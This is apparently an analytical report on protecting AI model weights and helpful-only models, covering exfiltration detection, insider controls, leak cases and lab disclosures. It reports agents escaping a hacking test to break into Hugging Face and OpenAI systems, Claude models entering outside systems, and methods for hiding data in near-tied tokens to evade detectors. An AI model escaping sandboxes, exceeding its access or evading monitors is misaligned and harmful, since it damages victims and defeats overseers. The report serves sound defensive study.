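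The check can't require an exact match, because chips round numbers slightly differently between runs. When two tokens are almost tied, an uncompromised server sometimes picks the other one. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could happen at only about 2% of positions, so an intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data there. If each of these positions has two acceptable tokens, it can carry one bit, so a 1,000-token answer could hide about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. This estimate is simplified. For instance, it assumes that the intruder has no time to search through many possible answers for one with more near-ties.

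The team also measured a bound without that assumption, by counting the tokens their detector would accept at each position. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data, so stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about that much text every day would take more than 200 days instead of one. It is less clear how many legitimate tokens the detector would flag, since the paper gives the rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

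The bound also holds only if the checking computer works as intended, nobody alters the logs, the intruder doesn't know which answers the lab will check, and data has no other way to leave, such as a signal hidden in the timing of the replies. An insider who runs the checking system could defeat it.

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) left each security team to decide when suspicious tokens should set off an alarm, which turned out to be hard. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first token their method classed as dangerous. Over 250 answers, the rule set off an alarm on nearly all honest traffic. It also completely missed an intruder who did not know the seed, because that intruder used only likely-looking tokens.

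Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and each answer can move the score up or down depending on whether it contains mismatches that rounding rarely explains. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The chance of even one false alarm stays below 1% however long the lab keeps watching, provided the prompts and equipment remain like those used during setup. The method always caught the intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model.

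An intruder who knows the seed can hide much better by altering only tokens that were nearly tied with another choice. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the new method missed every attack of this kind within 250 answers, at leak rates of up to about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, and a 2-gigabyte add-on would take about 530 billion. A helpful-only model with a few testers will probably never write that much, so its low traffic helps protect it. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers, and an intruder who had already copied the encrypted weights could then decrypt them.

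A lab using the method on a helpful-only model would also have to calibrate it on that model's traffic, because prompts about dangerous biology differ from ordinary ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that their guarantee may not hold when the prompts change.

### People who only send prompts

Encryption, egress limits and sealed hardware protect a helpful-only model's weights, but they don't detect a tester who misuses the model by typing questions into it. To defend against that, a lab needs to know who asked what and why.

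Each user needs a named account, because if testers share a login, reviewers can see from the log that someone asked for an exploit but not who. Automated test programs also need accounts, each tied to the person responsible for the program. At the start of a session, the user states its purpose, ideally by choosing an approved project from a list, so that software can compare the session with that project's plan.

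The system then records every prompt and answer, with the time, the account, the model version and any tools the model used. RAND asks for logs that people can add to but not edit. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on and makes the tampering visible. To protect against stronger attackers, RAND suggests sending the logs over a one-way hardware link to a separate network. An attacker who takes over the model's server can then stop sending new entries, which should set off an alarm, but can't reach the old ones.

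Reviewers can't read every exchange, so software has to choose which ones they see. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes practices at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists several kinds of automated detector, including classifiers trained to spot misuse and language models instructed to look for it. Dangerous requests are normal in tests of a helpful-only model, so a more useful signal is a mismatch between a request and its stated purpose, such as a biology tester asking how to break into a named company's network.

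At SL4, RAND calls for every communication with the protected system to fit one of a few well-understood patterns, and for anything else to raise an alert. This is realistic for a small test in which a dozen people follow a written plan, though it would be impractical for a public chatbot with a billion users.

Reviewers should come from outside the testing team and report to a different manager, because people are slow to suspect colleagues and even more reluctant to accuse their own manager. But the people best able to recognize a dangerous biology answer often work on the biology team. A lab can borrow a specialist from elsewhere or hire one from outside, though either choice adds another person who reads dangerous material and needs vetting.

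#### What the logs miss

An employee can hide their own questions in a large automated test. Suppose a test produces 20,000 answers and an employee adds five questions. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the answers has only about a 5% chance of seeing an answer to any of the five. Comparing every prompt with the registered list of questions would find all five in seconds, as long as the employee can't edit the list.

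A careful employee can also split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several weeks. RAND therefore recommends looking for patterns across all of a user's sessions and across all users. This helps, but a reviewer still has to recognize that the parts form a dangerous request.

Logs also miss any use of the model outside the logged interface, such as loading a snapshot directly on a research server, so a lab should make that interface the only one that can get the key. Logs don't record what happens to an answer afterward either, and an employee can photograph the screen or remember the important part. If the approved project calls for the same dangerous answer the employee wants, the log will contain nothing unusual.

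#### The logs as a target

A complete log of a helpful-only model puts the harmful answers that the public product would refuse to give in one place. The log of an attack-generation model is also a collection of working attacks, as easy to steal and use as any other. Checking answers for hidden data adds to the problem because the lab must keep prompts, answers and seeds to do it.

The lab can reduce the danger by separating each session's metadata from its contents. Most reviewers need only the account, time, project and detector's result. The full text can stay encrypted under a key that takes two people to release, and a second log should record who opens the text. The protection described earlier for running models doesn't cover these stored sessions, because NVIDIA explicitly excludes data that an application writes to its own logs.

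Deciding how long to keep the full text is harder. Insider misuse is often discovered late, and investigators will want the old records, but a working biology protocol is just as dangerous five years later. A reasonable compromise is to delete the most harmful answers soon after review and keep their hashes and session details. This leaves the chain of hashes intact, and if an exact copy of a deleted answer turns up elsewhere, the lab can still match it to a session.

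### Personnel measures and their limits

Technical controls depend on most of their operators being honest, and screening is meant to make that more likely. According to Gekker and colleagues, the checks that most technology companies buy usually cover only criminal records and past employment. Government clearance checks also cover debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and giving a false answer can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting parts of that system for AI labs and repeating the checks periodically and whenever a person's access changes significantly.

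Even thorough screening is likely to find little on a planted candidate. RAND notes that intelligence services can train people long before choosing a target, because many employers look for similar qualities. Senior employees can be spies too. Marcus Klingberg was deputy head of Israel's institute for biological research while passing information about its weapons work to the Soviet Union. At a lab, the most senior people may also be the least screened, because they founded the company or because the people who run the checks work for them.

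Separation of duties limits what any one person can do after passing the screening. For the biology test, one person would make the model, another would control its key, a third would approve the testers and a fourth would read the logs, so a thief among them would need help. A patient insider can get around this by changing jobs every year or two and keeping the old permissions, so the lab has to remove those permissions at every move. A senior insider can give orders to all four people, so the key holder and the log reader should answer to different executives, and the security team needs the authority to refuse a request from either executive. Small teams may not have enough people for this. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict rules can create single points of failure, such as one specialist whom nobody else can replace or check.

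To offboard someone who leaves, the lab closes their accounts, collects their physical login keys, changes any passwords they shared, stops automated jobs that run under their name and gives their models in the inventory a new owner. Contractors and outside testers need the same treatment on the day their work ends. It also makes sense to review the person's recent activity, but people often decide to leave long before they say so, and a review of the last two weeks would miss copying that an insider finished months earlier. A lab also can't take back what a person remembers, and Thiergart notes that a valuable training secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code. A departing executive may stay on as an adviser or investor and keep access that nobody thinks to end.

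Reporting channels depend on colleagues noticing something, so they work best for insiders whose behavior changes, such as an employee who has become bitter or starts working odd hours. A patient agent may give colleagues nothing to notice. RAND wants the company to investigate every report. When the suspect is senior, an employee may reasonably fear that the report will reach that person, and in a team of six a few details are enough to reveal who wrote it. Sending reports to someone outside the company reduces that fear, but the recipient needs enough technical knowledge to judge the complaint.

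Some measures work partly by making insiders unsure of what the lab can see. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, which should deter people acting on impulse. It also suggests occasional integrity tests, but admits that nobody knows how well they predict behavior. It proposes catching patient insiders who have learned the visible rules with monitoring systems that most staff don't know about and decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective. Senior security staff would be the most likely to know where the decoys are, so someone outside that team should place a few of them.

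## Case reports: leaks, insiders and intrusions

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case, as of December 2025, of anyone stealing the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private. Nothing made public by early December 2026 overturns that finding. But employees and outsiders have gained access to other things that AI companies try to protect, and in July 2026 models running without their usual safeguards broke into another company on their own.

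### Weights that got out

The best-known leak of weights involved a model that its developer had already shared. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The weakness was Meta's distribution method, which gave approved researchers complete copies that Meta could no longer control.

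LLaMA had no refusal training, so the leak exposed a model without safeguards. The leak caused little obvious harm, probably because LLaMA was weak by today's standards. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023.

Two smaller cases come closer to theft of closed weights. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures, announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories, and copies of its image models soon circulated online. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older language models. The leaked copy was compressed, which supports RAND's advice that labs should plan for thieves who settle for less than the full file. Bengio and colleagues' finding was presumably about leading models, and it still seems to hold for those.

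### Documents, messages and meetings

Intruders and insiders have had more success obtaining AI companies' internal communications than their models. In early 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to the New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so no model leaked, with or without safeguards. There is no public explanation of how the intruder got in or how OpenAI found out.

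OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the intruder had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. The company said he had leaked other information, while he said the dismissal was political.

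Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had permission to see the material he took. According to US prosecutors, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models in its data centers, but did not include a model. Ding first copied the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring. During the same period he was negotiating a senior job at a Chinese startup, and he later founded one of his own.

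Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding. He said he only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office to make him appear to be there while he was in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

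A check of Ding's last few weeks at Google would have missed most of the copying, which ended about eight months before he resigned. An egress limit designed for weights would have missed it too. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. The jury rejected this, but access that broad is a weakness that compartmentalization is meant to fix.

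In a more recent criminal case, an OpenAI engineer is accused of planting a recording device in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Executives often discussed confidential research, products and dealings with governments in that room, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). An OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found the recorder on September 30, 2026, plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said the device had advanced encryption and a way of transferring data that was meant to escape monitoring. On October 9 the FBI arrested the engineer, who had joined OpenAI in 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. He has pleaded not guilty.

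If the charges are true, the engineer needed little more than ordinary access to the building. The FBI alleges that he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. It also alleges that he used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot how to build a recorder and encrypt its recordings. The room searches are unlikely to look suspicious at a company where people book rooms all day, and OpenAI would not have seen the chatbot questions if the chatbot was another company's.

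OpenAI says it suspended the engineer's network access, took back his equipment and restricted where he could go in the office. But a security camera allegedly filmed him on October 5 checking behind the television for the missing recorder, and around the same day he allegedly left a bag containing a similar device in another room. Forlini calls this a "continued breakdown in security". Some of the breakdown may have been deliberate, because OpenAI was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

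OpenAI said in mid-October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, and neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak. It is unclear what he planned to do with the recordings. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would help protect files but do little about a microphone in a room where people are authorized to talk freely. The sweep found this one. The shielded rooms that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for their two highest levels might have kept a hidden device from transmitting, though not from recording.

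Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. The work took place under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, says the agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and staff chats about advanced AI models.

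Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they did not reach customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or any weights. By its account, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it disabled the software until the vendor confirmed a fix.

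Cathedral's draft report describes a serious mismatch between what attackers can now do and how well the most sensitive US technology is defended. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the program's rules and not honestly disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

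Each side has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that connecting outside software to internal systems is difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better. The case is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights, which the agents never reached, but better evidence of how well it protects written material about its models. An attacker could learn from chats about an unreleased model who works on it, what it can do and where the company keeps it.

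### Entry through a contractor

Leaked information of this kind helped a group of outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a handful of people in a private online forum began using it on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in through the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies training for AI models.

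The forum existed to gather information about unreleased models, according to The Next Web. The group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg published the story on April 21, about two weeks after the access began, and reported that the group was still using the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

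The group obtained inference access to a model whose classifiers monitored requests without blocking them, but not to the helpful-only version. It reportedly did not use the model for hacking. If so, classifiers for dangerous requests had nothing to flag, and only a check on who was using the contractor's access could have exposed the group. People with worse intentions could have had the same access for those two weeks.

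David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He added that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for that, and a state's ability to get in does not show that it did. His point about the number of people with access also applies to helpful-only models. A lab can give far fewer people access to a test model than to a product, but those people often include outside evaluators, and in this case the unauthorized access came through an evaluation contractor.

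### A test with the safeguards off

The most serious incident of 2026 involved OpenAI's own models rather than a thief or a malicious employee. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. While looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

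Most of the activity came from an internally deployed research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it. Some of the activity also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also took some private data and copied part of it to places the public could see. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

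OpenAI had weakened or left out several protections to find out the most its models could do. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the classifiers that normally stop high-risk hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a longer list that includes protections unrelated to refusals.

| Protection | During the July test | What OpenAI found afterward |
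|---|---|---|
| Refusal of hacking requests | Reduced | No separate estimate |
| Classifiers that block high-risk hacking | Off | No separate estimate |
| ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software | Absent | Models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
| Automatic review of agents' actions | Off | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Not running on this test | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |

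OpenAI reduced refusals and switched off the classifiers because it needed to measure the models' full ability. It could still have monitored the models' reasoning, since monitoring can raise an alarm without changing the result. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents this way, but it did not monitor these tests.

The estimates in the last column probably overstate how much the missing protections would have helped. OpenAI made its monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior after studying the incident, and the claim about a day's warning refers to the system it had deployed by late August. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the events before the break-in give reason to doubt that anyone would have.

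By May 26, agents in a training run had gained unintended internet access, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, and on July 5 responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI removed the exposed credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

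The main break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on July 16. A day later OpenAI, which had not yet realized that its own models were the intruder, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network prompted a new investigation, which led to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's tools had produced usable warnings weeks earlier. According to OpenAI, one team had seen signs of what agents were doing in May, but the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know its significance.

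OpenAI then had to find and secure the main model. By July 23 it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped training and running the main model and everything derived from it. On July 28 it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. On July 29 staff found and shut down one more little-used snapshot from the same family. OpenAI moved the family's snapshots into restricted storage, deleted the copies left in their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Even with a determined company-wide search, it took six more days after July 23 to find the last snapshot, which is a good argument for keeping an inventory from the start.

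Stored attacks also proved dangerous, as they would be if stolen. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and attack code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

OpenAI has not reported that any outsider obtained the weights of these models. But its agents gained access to cloud credentials and made changes that may have opened a small part of the research environment to internet traffic. A test like this can therefore weaken the protection around a lab's other models, even when nobody intends to steal them.

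The incident also gives some idea of what a criminal could do with such a model, because the victim was a real company with working defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws without anyone directing them to Hugging Face. A thief might not easily match this, because the agents that drove the incident used an exceptional amount of computing power to reason and were unusually persistent. OpenAI found that most of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. However, a thief could choose an easier target and give clearer instructions.

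OpenAI has since tightened its rules for such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards entered outside systems during tests. Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions by their own models.

### What never becomes public

All of these cases are known because someone noticed, and in several of them that took a long time.

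| Case | Time from the first known breach to discovery | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | About 19 months | A new upload, then news of his startup |
| Claude's earliest known intrusion during a test | About seven months | A search of old test records |
| OpenAI's agents | Nearly eight weeks from first internet access to the decisive alert | Unusual activity in OpenAI's network |
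| Mythos Preview | About two weeks before it became public | A press report |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Unclear, probably days | A physical search |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Same day, by Anthropic's account | Monitoring, then Cathedral's own report |

The intruders in the last row meant to report what they had done, so the short delay is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic would catch a patient spy. Ding might have kept his secret longer if he had not uploaded more files and promoted his company in public, and a thief who takes weights for private use has no reason to do either.

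The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others, because undetected thefts go unreported. People notice published weights almost at once, as they did with the LLaMA leak, and no leading closed model has appeared online that way. A state would keep stolen weights secret. If, for illustration, each secret theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, there would be an 80% chance of hearing nothing after one theft and about a 51% chance after three. Nobody knows the true figure, but the experience of RAND's experts suggests that it is low for thefts by states.

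Victims often fail to notice intrusions too. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three companies whose systems Claude entered during tests did not detect it. Anthropic found those three cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed some records, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about those tests, but Anthropic could run the search only because it had kept the records. Someone who copies a model snapshot from a research server may leave no transcript to search.

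Companies can also keep a discovered intrusion secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 break-in. When they do disclose one, they decide how much outsiders may check. OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to analyze the Hugging Face incident, and they produced a 91-page report. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, the alert of July 5 and the agents' final push into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

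Misuse of inference access is the kind of incident least likely to become public. No lab appears to have reported an employee using a helpful-only model for harmful private purposes. This may not have happened, or labs may have missed it or handled it quietly as a personnel matter. No weights file would have gone missing, and California's reporting rules would not cover most such cases. Even when people used Mythos Preview without permission, the public learned of it because people who knew about the access talked to a reporter.

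## What the labs disclose, compared with the standards

Anthropic and OpenAI have published a lot about their internal security in 2026, much of it after the summer's incidents. Nearly all of it describes how they protect frontier models in general. Anthropic briefly explains how it handles its helpful-only versions, while OpenAI's main security document doesn't mention helpful-only models.

Anthropic's fullest accounts are the risk reports it publishes every three to six months under its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first came out in February and the second in August. The nearest equivalent is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and Europe's Code of Practice. The framework's process for assessing severe risks covers released models. It extends to internal models only in some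 cases, and only for risks that come from evading oversight, so it probably would not cover an employee who gets dangerous help from a helpful-only model. The framework's short chapter on security is broader and includes unreleased weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made since July, as do OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* is about OpenAI's strongest hacking model at the time.

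In the table, "general" marks a measure that a company describes for its models as a whole, without mentioning versions that lack safeguards. "Not disclosed" means the point is missing from OpenAI's framework and its two statements, or from Anthropic's August statement and what it published in February about its helpful-only versions, monitoring and weight security. The table omits the longer-term plans in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers were not checked, so their absence does not indicate that they disclose less.

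| Measure | Company | Stated in place | Promised | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of internal models | Anthropic | Public list by category; mentions helpful-only versions | – | Number of versions and copies; deletion dates |
| | OpenAI | Central record of research jobs (general) | – | Any list of internal models |
| Who may use helpful-only versions | Anthropic | The purposes they serve | Controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker protections (general) | Number of users; who approves them |
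| | OpenAI | Access to unreleased models for authorized staff only (general) | – | Purposes, users and approvals |
| Multi-party authorization | Anthropic | A second employee approves access to weights (general) | – | Exceptions; whether the rule covers prompting |
| | OpenAI | Multi-party approval for unreleased weights (general) | – | Exceptions; whether the rule covers prompting |
| Logging and review of prompts | Anthropic | Automated review of a sample of internal use (general) | – | Coverage of helpful-only versions |
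| | OpenAI | Monitoring of strong models that use tools (general) | – | Review of prompts that involve no tools |
| Insider program | Anthropic | Monitoring for malicious insiders (general) | – | Vetting of staff |
| | OpenAI | Screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity (general) | – | Which insiders it expects to stop |
| Egress limits | Anthropic | Bandwidth limits; clusters block outbound traffic by default (general) | – | The size of the limits |
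| | OpenAI | Restricted egress by default (general) | – | The size of the limits |
| Isolation | Anthropic | Separate networks; stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests | Updated monitor for some paused training | Whether helpful-only versions have their own network |
| | OpenAI | Offline training and evaluation of frontier models (general) | Immediate shutdown of a job | How it isolates its attack-generation models |
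| Outside testing | Anthropic | Rules for evaluators who use models with reduced cyber safeguards | Similar rules for Mythos 5 partners | Vetting of evaluators' staff |
| | OpenAI | Security audits; assessors working on site (general) | – | Whether evaluators get helpful-only versions |

### Inventories

Anthropic comes closest to the inventory that *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes. In February, Anthropic sorted its models into categories and described the uses and abilities of each category. One category consists of internal models used to produce training data, score other models' answers or do research. None of them was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time.

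SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reported in August that Anthropic had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the company intends to keep this "Model 2" for internal use. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Extra protection is worth most for a model like this, which has no public counterpart. If Anthropic makes a helpful-only version of Model 2, that version must be among its most sensitive files.

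Anthropic makes a helpful-only version whenever it tests a production model. Its February list of Claude models has 19 names, though it may not have made helpful-only versions of the oldest. It is unknown how many of these versions still exist. Anthropic keeps at least some of them into the next generation, since it used the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 to audit Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *Control Room* instead describes a central system, announced in November, that keeps a live record of every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. Staff or monitoring software can order the system to stop a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the next time the job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. A stop order takes up to 35 seconds to work because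 the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests. OpenAI applies this last rule to all research on frontier models and is extending it to other research.

Control Room would help if someone started a forgotten snapshot on OpenAI's research servers. But a snapshot that nobody is running has no job to track, so the system probably would not have shortened the six-day search for the last copy after the Hugging Face incident. To find stored copies faster, OpenAI would need a registry of stored weights like the one in Europe's Code. Neither company publicly describes one. Companies have little reason to publish a registry's contents, which would show thieves where to find the weights, but they could let an auditor confirm that the registry exists and is complete.

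### Who may use a version without refusals

Anthropic lists three uses for its helpful-only models: measuring dangerous abilities, producing training data for classifiers, and simulating users with dangerous knowledge in audits of other models. It does not "generally" use them in Claude Code, its coding agent, or for everyday advice. That division is sensible, though "generally" allows exceptions. Anthropic doesn't say how many people can prompt these models or how it approves those people. RAND's caps don't cover them.

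Access controls matter more for these models because written instructions barely restrain them. When Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, the model rarely refused anything, even when the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) told it to refuse. The few refusals involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights, and were hard to reproduce. A lab therefore can't give a whole department access to such a model and rely on an instruction to answer only questions about an approved project.

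People outside the labs also use some reduced-refusal models. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for US national security agencies, is an ordinary Claude model with light extra training to refuse less in classified work. In tests, it cooperated with misuse more often than the ordinary model, sometimes on kinds of request that Anthropic had not meant to allow. Its users work on accredited government networks and need at least a Secret clearance, which is stricter screening than either company describes for its own staff. But as of February, Anthropic did not monitor how they used the model.

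Far more people had access to models with one important safeguard turned off. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to give feedback on its models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with access at roughly 50,000, and only the vendors had vetted them.

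*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on the company's second risk report, explains why the gap lasted so long. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Anthropic later had a newer model search the transcripts it still held. Excluding deliberate attack tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and none showed worrying misuse. The company also argues that real help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations. The models presumably still had their refusal training, which would mean the contractors were not using helpful-only versions.

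This case shows that a control in the "stated in place" column may not be running. Anthropic's February report listed these classifiers among the protections on its stronger models, but by then they had been off for tens of thousands of contractors for nine months. The company had not noticed the gap. A published list of controls shows what a company intends and believes, so someone still has to test them.

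Anthropic's August report considers another way to reach a model without classifiers: hijacking an agent that is exempt from them. An attacker could plant a prompt injection on a web page and make the agent work on a biological weapon. Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely to give an attacker meaningful help. It reasons that if the method worked well, criminals would already be hijacking agents on a large scale to get free computing, and no large scheme of this kind seems to have succeeded. This is decent evidence about mass attacks, but weaker evidence about a state or a well-informed insider who needs to hijack only one agent and knows which one to choose.

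Under OpenAI's framework, only authorized personnel have "interface access" to unreleased model parameters. The company regularly reviews their access and caps how fast they can use it. The term "interface access" comes from Europe's Code, where it refers to reaching the weights through software, so it may not cover someone who only types prompts. OpenAI has helpful-only models, since Wallace and colleagues used the one made from o3, but its framework has no separate rule for them.

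The Astra statement has a similar gap. OpenAI names two dangers, malicious people using the model and the model acting without permission, and notes that the second applies inside the company as well as outside. The defenses it describes against malicious people are refusals, classifiers and stricter treatment of risky accounts. These defenses are designed for customers, and a helpful-only or reduced-safeguard version of the model lacks at least one of them.

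### Two-person approval

At both companies, one person acting alone should not be able to access the weights. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its access controls for unreleased weights, along with encryption, multi-factor login and detailed logs. These rules should also cover helpful-only weights, since those are unreleased. Neither company indicates that a tester needs a second person's approval to prompt a helpful-only model, the step that matters most for insider misuse.

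The published descriptions also omit most of the details that determine whether a two-person rule works. Neither company says whether a senior executive must approve full copies, as RAND asks, whether the second person must come from another team, how long an approval lasts, or whether anyone can override the rule in an emergency. Anthropic removed a note about its two-person rule from the public February report. In August it listed the same ten security controls but withheld caveats on six of them, without saying which six. Readers can't tell whether those caveats are minor exceptions or serious gaps. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish its weak points, but only people with the full text can compare its rule with RAND's.

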